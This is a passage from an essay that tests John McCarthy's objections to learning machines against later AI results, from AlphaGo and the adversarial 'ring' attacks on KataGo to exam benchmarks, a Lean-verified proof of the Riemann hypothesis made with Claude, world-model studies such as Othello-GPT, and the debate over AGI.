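Here Q is the average result so far of continuations starting with the move, and P is the probability that the policy network gives it. N counts the visits to the position, n counts how often the search has tried this move, and c is a constant. The search therefore tries the policy network's favoured moves early, and returns to them less often unless they produce good results. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the outcome of one fast game played to the end, and uses this average to update Q for every move on the path to that position. After many thousands of repetitions, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

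In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016) that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing its own most famous move, in the second game, at one in ten thousand. It gave the same odds for the move with which Lee turned the fourth game around, so forward pruning still carried the old risk of giving a good move too little attention.

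*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from the rules and random play. A single network both proposed moves and judged positions, and the search no longer played fast games to the end. The search usually found better moves than the network proposed, so training adjusted the network to propose the moves the search had chosen and to predict who had won. The improved network then made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none, using a twelfth as many of Google's AI chips.

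DeepMind's programs pruned their search well, though they may have replaced the mechanism McCarthy thought was missing with computation instead of supplying it. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov, although evaluating each one took far more arithmetic. McCarthy had suggested holding chess tournaments under severe limits on computation, to reward understanding over speed, and AlphaGo Zero would have done well in a Go version. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

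But much of the computation had moved from the game into the training. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times as many in its first three days of training. DeepMind also never built in a step that divides the board. The lower layers of its networks do respond to small patches of the board, and the higher layers combine those responses, so the networks might have learned something like McCarthy's method on their own.

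Later experiments make that doubtful. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program built along the lines of AlphaGo Zero. Their attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

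A person who examined the ring as a separate problem and counted its liberties would see the danger. KataGo's network may estimate liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, which could work for chains of stones but fail when a chain closes into a loop. This explanation is a guess, but the failure is in the kind of local analysis McCarthy described.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already trained it on hand-made examples of such positions, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 percent of games. The researchers then put a program through nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers, and a fresh attacker won 81 percent. They also built a Go program on a transformer, to test whether the older type of network was to blame, and it lost 78 percent of its games to an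 attacker. Most of the successful attacks again used rings. McCarthy was right that research would overcome the weakness of Go programs "sooner or later", but it did not reliably give them the skill whose absence he had blamed for that weakness.

### From textbook chemistry to the Riemann hypothesis

The other missing ability McCarthy named was learning science from the Internet. His 2004 slides end with a list of open questions, including what people must build into an AI system before it can learn from books. Project Halo, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen funded through his company Vulcan, shows how far logical AI was from an answer. *Project Halo: Towards a Digital Aristotle* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) reports on its pilot study, in which three teams, one of them from the company behind Cyc, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in logic. Their programs then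 answered unseen questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for college credit, and explained their answers.

The best results were roughly equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. But the experts had done all the reading and had also translated the exam questions into logic. Encoding cost about $10,000 a page, so a thousand-page textbook would have cost about $10 million.

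Allen also founded the institute that built Aristo, a program for school science exams. In 2016, the best of several hundred entries in the institute's public contest got only about 60 percent on eighth-grade questions. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored more than 90 percent on the eighth-grade exam and 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Most of the gain came from language models that had trained on large amounts of ordinary text by filling in missing words, and then on sample exam questions. Aristo also searched a text collection for sentences relevant to each question, and nobody had to translate a textbook into logic.

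*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the same subject got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even though they could use the Web and usually spent more than half an hour on a question. The language model GPT-4 got 39 percent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 94 percent on a selection of the best questions, leaving later models little room to improve.

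Such answers have also become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the price of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. Across benchmarks, Epoch AI found that prices fell 13-fold a year on average, which would be about 47-fold over 18 months. These figures exclude the cost of training the models.

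A program could excel at exams, which test what people already know, and still be useless at producing new science. The clearest evidence that AI can do both comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026).

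The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough s this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to the other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that at every other zero the real part of s is exactly 1/2, which tightly limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

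Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for mathematics. No person could read that much carefully, but nobody had to, because Lean's kernel, a small core program with no neural network, checks every step. It accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Any bad guesses Claude made during the search could not endanger the result, because the kernel would have rejected a proof that relied on one.

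People still had to confirm that the formal statement was Riemann's and that the proof relied on no extra axioms, which was manageable because the statement is only a few lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). He also confirmed a second version, posted on November 25, that was more than 200 times shorter.

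Claude had learned its number theory largely from text, so in that field it had done what McCarthy said no program could do in 2005, and gone further. Chemists and biologists have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so they have to test an AI's new ideas by experiment.

McCarthy would have recognized the checking half of the arrangement, since he had published a paper on computer programs for checking mathematical proofs in 1962. In 2004 he told his audience that mathematical logic covers "all guaranteed correct reasoning" but not all good reasoning. Logical AI had failed worst at search. Here, Claude used what it had learned in training to choose which steps to try, and Lean's kernel only had to check the proof that Claude and Alpöge had found.

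## McCarthy's objections to learning machines, tested from 2020 to 2026

McCarthy's complaints about machines that learn from examples went beyond Go and textbooks. He doubted that they could use a fact that someone told them. He also thought researchers were building machines to find patterns in data, when intelligence requires working out what in the world produces the data. He gave small, concrete examples of each problem, so later networks can be tested on them.

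### Being told a fact

NETtalk, a neural network of the 1980s, learned to read English aloud by adjusting about 20,000 weights. McCarthy (1987) compared this with how a person learns in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft commentary that a journal published the following year. He wrote that an English speaker who is told that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in the official Chinese spelling of names can immediately read Chinese names aloud, and that she clearly doesn't do this by "instantly adjusting thousands of synaptic connections".

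McCarthy called the missing property *elaboration tolerance*, the ability of a representation to take in additional phenomena without anyone having to rebuild it. His other example was a network by Hinton and three colleagues that classified rooms by their contents. Its inputs were facts about one room, such as whether it contained a stove. But a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and no list of its contents expresses that. In logic, one can add a sentence such as

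between(x, kitchen, dining-room) → butlers-pantry(x)

and leave everything else alone. The network would need inputs for relations between rooms. In a house with ten rooms, there are 360 ways for one room to lie between two others. McCarthy suspected that the designers would have to build an entirely different network, and that the old one would have "no salvage value".

Artur Garcez, a computer scientist in London, replied to the manifesto the same year in *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (Garcez, 2005). He proposed *fibring*, in which the activity of one network changes the weights of another. If the first network outputs a number x, and the second uses it as the weight on its own input, also x, together they calculate x² exactly for every x. A standard network can only approximate x² over a limited range. Garcez hoped engineers could use fibring to join a robot's separately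 trained vision and planning networks. He had also shown that groups of networks can represent some relations, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to make networks learn general rules with variables, like the one about the pantry.

Language models handle McCarthy's example in a related way. A transformer's trained weights stay fixed while people use it, but it recalculates for every input how much each word should draw on the others. If the prompt contains a sentence about the letter Q, the model can draw on that sentence when it reaches the name Qin. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could use an invented word defined in its prompt. Told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. McCarthy was right that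 a system can use a new fact without changing thousands of connections, and neural networks turned out to be capable of this too.

Training a fact into a model's weights can work less well than putting it in the prompt. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through further training. The models were generally better at drawing simple consequences, such as reversing a comparison, when the facts were in the prompt. One of the researchers was James McClelland, who had helped build the room network that McCarthy criticized.

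A model loses a fact given in the prompt when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it and puts it into the next prompt. And the DERELAB tests of defaults and exceptions showed that a model can identify a new fact as weakening its conclusion and still keep the conclusion.

### Patterns and things

Some early AI researchers thought the essence of intelligence was predicting the next item in a sequence. McCarthy (1998), in *Roofs and Boxes*, tried to refute this idea with an imaginary billiard ball. It rolls without friction around a rectangular arena and bounces off the walls and some rectangular boxes. Roofs hide parts of the arena but don't affect the ball's path. Once a second, a device above the arena outputs 1 if the ball is visible and 0 if it isn't. The problem is to predict the ones and zeros without being told about the arena.

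A simpler, one-dimensional version shows what the observer has to discover. The ball moves back and forth along ten positions, one position per second, with a roof over positions 7 and 8. The output repeats every 18 seconds: eleven ones, two zeros, three ones, two zeros. If a box is placed at position 8, the ball turns back at 7 and the output becomes eleven ones and one zero, repeating. An observer who knows only this pattern can continue it, but has to start again if the roof grows to cover position 6 as well. Working out where the roof and the box are would let the observer calculate that the output will then be nine ones and three zeros.

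McCarthy's arena is much harder, because a ball moving at an angle usually takes a long time to repeat its path, if it ever does. He also considered giving the observer a button that turns the ball by 0.01 degrees. The ball must then roll about 57 metres before it is a centimetre off its old course, so the output changes only after a delay. A patient observer who has thought of roofs and boxes can still use the button to locate them. McCarthy concluded that a learning program must find out what is in the world, not just find regularities in its data.

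One response is to build the idea of hidden objects into the program. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) describes a logic-based system built this way. Its designers tested whether it could work out where hidden objects were in 20 tasks in which objects moved across a grid and sometimes hid one another. They argued that neural networks struggle with such tasks because it is hard to give them the prior knowledge that objects persist.

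But McCarthy's argument can also support neural networks. If good prediction requires knowledge of objects, a network that learns to predict well enough may have to acquire that knowledge. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a board game in which players turn over discs trapped between their own. Their small transformer, Othello-GPT, learned to predict moves from 20 million games of random legal play. It received only the names of the squares where players moved, not the rules or the board.

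Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. A version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 percent, which showed that the model had not just memorized games. The researchers then trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe misidentified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for probes trained on an untrained network. The researchers could also control Othello-GPT's predicted moves by altering its internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven other language models also learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

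Othello-GPT had therefore inferred something like McCarthy's hidden arena. But McCarthy valued a fact because it could serve many purposes, and a network might represent the board only well enough to choose legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could use such knowledge for new tasks. They assigned a 0 or a 1 at random to each Othello board, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Networks trained to output the whole board often produced boards with some discs wrong but the correct legal next moves.

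Vafa and colleagues also ran a test with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly in systems it hadn't encountered. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton went further by explaining the ellipses with a force:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. If the network had found this law, it should have been easy to teach it to output forces. The researchers gave it 1 percent of the true forces for our solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor. They then trained it on the sizes of the forces in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. In one sample of systems the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),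 which doesn't involve distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

They ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten of its force values, and had to predict the rest. Most results were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law when asked. The test was rather harsh, however, because the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces.

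In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the positions, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

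Their new network still didn't find Newton's law. When it could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, but the force less well. The network had become a Kepler. When the researchers let it use only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and probes recovered the force almost perfectly. The reason is that over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

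r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t) · Δt² / |r(t)|³

where r is now the planet's position measured from the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network with only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it has to calculate the pull.

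This supports McCarthy in one respect. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that calculated forces, so training for prediction alone would favour the network that captured less of the cause. But McCarthy would probably have recommended building in a concept of force, and Liu and colleagues did not have to. They only had to limit the network's memory, though they knew to limit it to two positions because they were already familiar with Newton's law. Since they looked for the force with probes, it remains unclear whether their network could use it for a new task.

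### Appearance and reality

McCarthy thought most research on machine learning was about classifying appearances, while a robot has to infer the reality behind them. *Challenges to Machine Learning*, his slides for a talk, gives John Dalton's discovery of atoms as an example. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Dalton's theory explains such ratios by small numbers of atoms in each molecule. We now know that a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms, each of mass 1, and one oxygen atom of mass 16. A program had already rediscovered laws that relate known quantities, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies. McCarthy thought inventing a new kind of thing, as Dalton had, was more creative and would be harder for computers.

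He also devised a puzzle in which the player sees a ring of 13 coloured positions and can click on any of them. Four coloured strips, layered on top of one another, produce this appearance. Each position shows the colour of the highest strip there, or the background if no strip covers it. A click moves the strip showing at that position one place around the ring without moving the others.

The blue strip is six positions long and lies on top of the orange strip, which is eight long. Since 6 + 8 is more than 13, blue always covers some of orange, and at most seven orange positions are visible at once. Suppose the player sees orange at positions 5 to 11, then moves blue one place and sees orange at positions 4 to 10. A player who classifies appearances has seen two orange strips of length seven, but one who assumes that orange stayed still while blue moved can infer that orange runs from 4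 to 11 and is eight long.

*The elephant in the dark* (Grossman, 2006) reports that McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1999 and spoke at Imperial College London on August 31, 2006, about recent progress on it with Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero. Muggleton had pioneered inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that account for its examples. McCarthy wanted to give such a program ideas like "body" and "behind" and have it infer the number of strips and their colours, lengths and order, whereas many machine learning researchers thought a computer should work everything out from scratch. The AI pioneer Donald Michie solved the puzzle faster than any other person, but McCarthy said machines would eventually do better.

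Neural networks have become good at a more practical version of the problem, recovering solid shapes from flat pictures. VGGT, a transformer that Wang, Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, takes up to hundreds of photographs of a scene and works out where the cameras were and how far away each visible surface is. Its designers built in very little geometry, but they trained it on scenes whose true three-dimensional measurements were known. The hard part of McCarthy's puzzle was discovering that there was a three-dimensional reality at all, and VGGT's training data supplied that. Meta's SAM 3D, also from 2025, estimates the complete shape of an object from one photograph, including the sides the camera can't see.

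McCarthy was also interested in touch. People can find a pocketknife without looking, and he told his London audience about an informal experiment in which people who could only feel a statuette inside a paper bag drew it almost as well as if they could see it. He had been trying to get Stanford to build a robotic pickpocket. *NeuralFeels with Neural Fields* (Suresh, Qi and colleagues, 2024) made partial progress toward this. Its robot hand turned an unfamiliar object in its fingers and modeled the object's shape using a camera and touch sensors. Touch helped most when something blocked the camera's view, but the system didn't rely on touch alone, which a pickpocket has to do.

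General-purpose language models have done less well with shapes and space. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 four points out of ten for visual processing, which includes spatial reasoning. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

### Has human-level AI arrived, and should it be the goal?

Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close to McCarthy's "human-level AI", as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten equally weighted abilities taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got no points for storing new long-term memories, the ability a reader uses to remember on Tuesday how to pronounce Q after learning it on Monday.

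Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They pointed out that no human is good at everything, so it is unfair to require this of a machine, and that a general intelligence needn't resemble a human one. They also rejected the objection that language models have no model of the world. In their view, having one means being able to predict what would happen if things were different, and language models can predict that a glass dropped on a tile floor will shatter and a pillow won't. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network shows the weakness of this reply, since it predicted orbits very accurately without finding the law behind them. But people also predict that glasses will break without knowing the physics, so the orbit study doesn't show that language models fall short of human level.

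The two groups disagree partly because Hendrycks and colleagues count a missing ability against a system however strong it is elsewhere, while Chen and colleagues allow strengths to make up for gaps. McCarthy's definition doesn't determine which approach is right. But it includes achieving goals, and many human goals take months, so memory is hard to dismiss.

In 2025 most researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The AAAI, which had published the manifesto, surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. McCarthy had given the same answer in 2004 when he asked whether "more of the same" would be enough. Opinions may have shifted since the survey.

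Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) rejected McCarthy's goal itself in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They argued that the shared name hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build, that a vague goal makes claims of progress hard to test, and that pursuing it makes choices about what society wants from AI look purely technical. They recommended that researchers pursue many specific goals and that more people outside the field help choose them. The dispute between Hendrycks's and Chen's groups supports their point about hidden disagreement. But McCarthy had described a drawback of specific goals. A program such as MYCIN can do well at a narrow task without any common sense because its users supply it.
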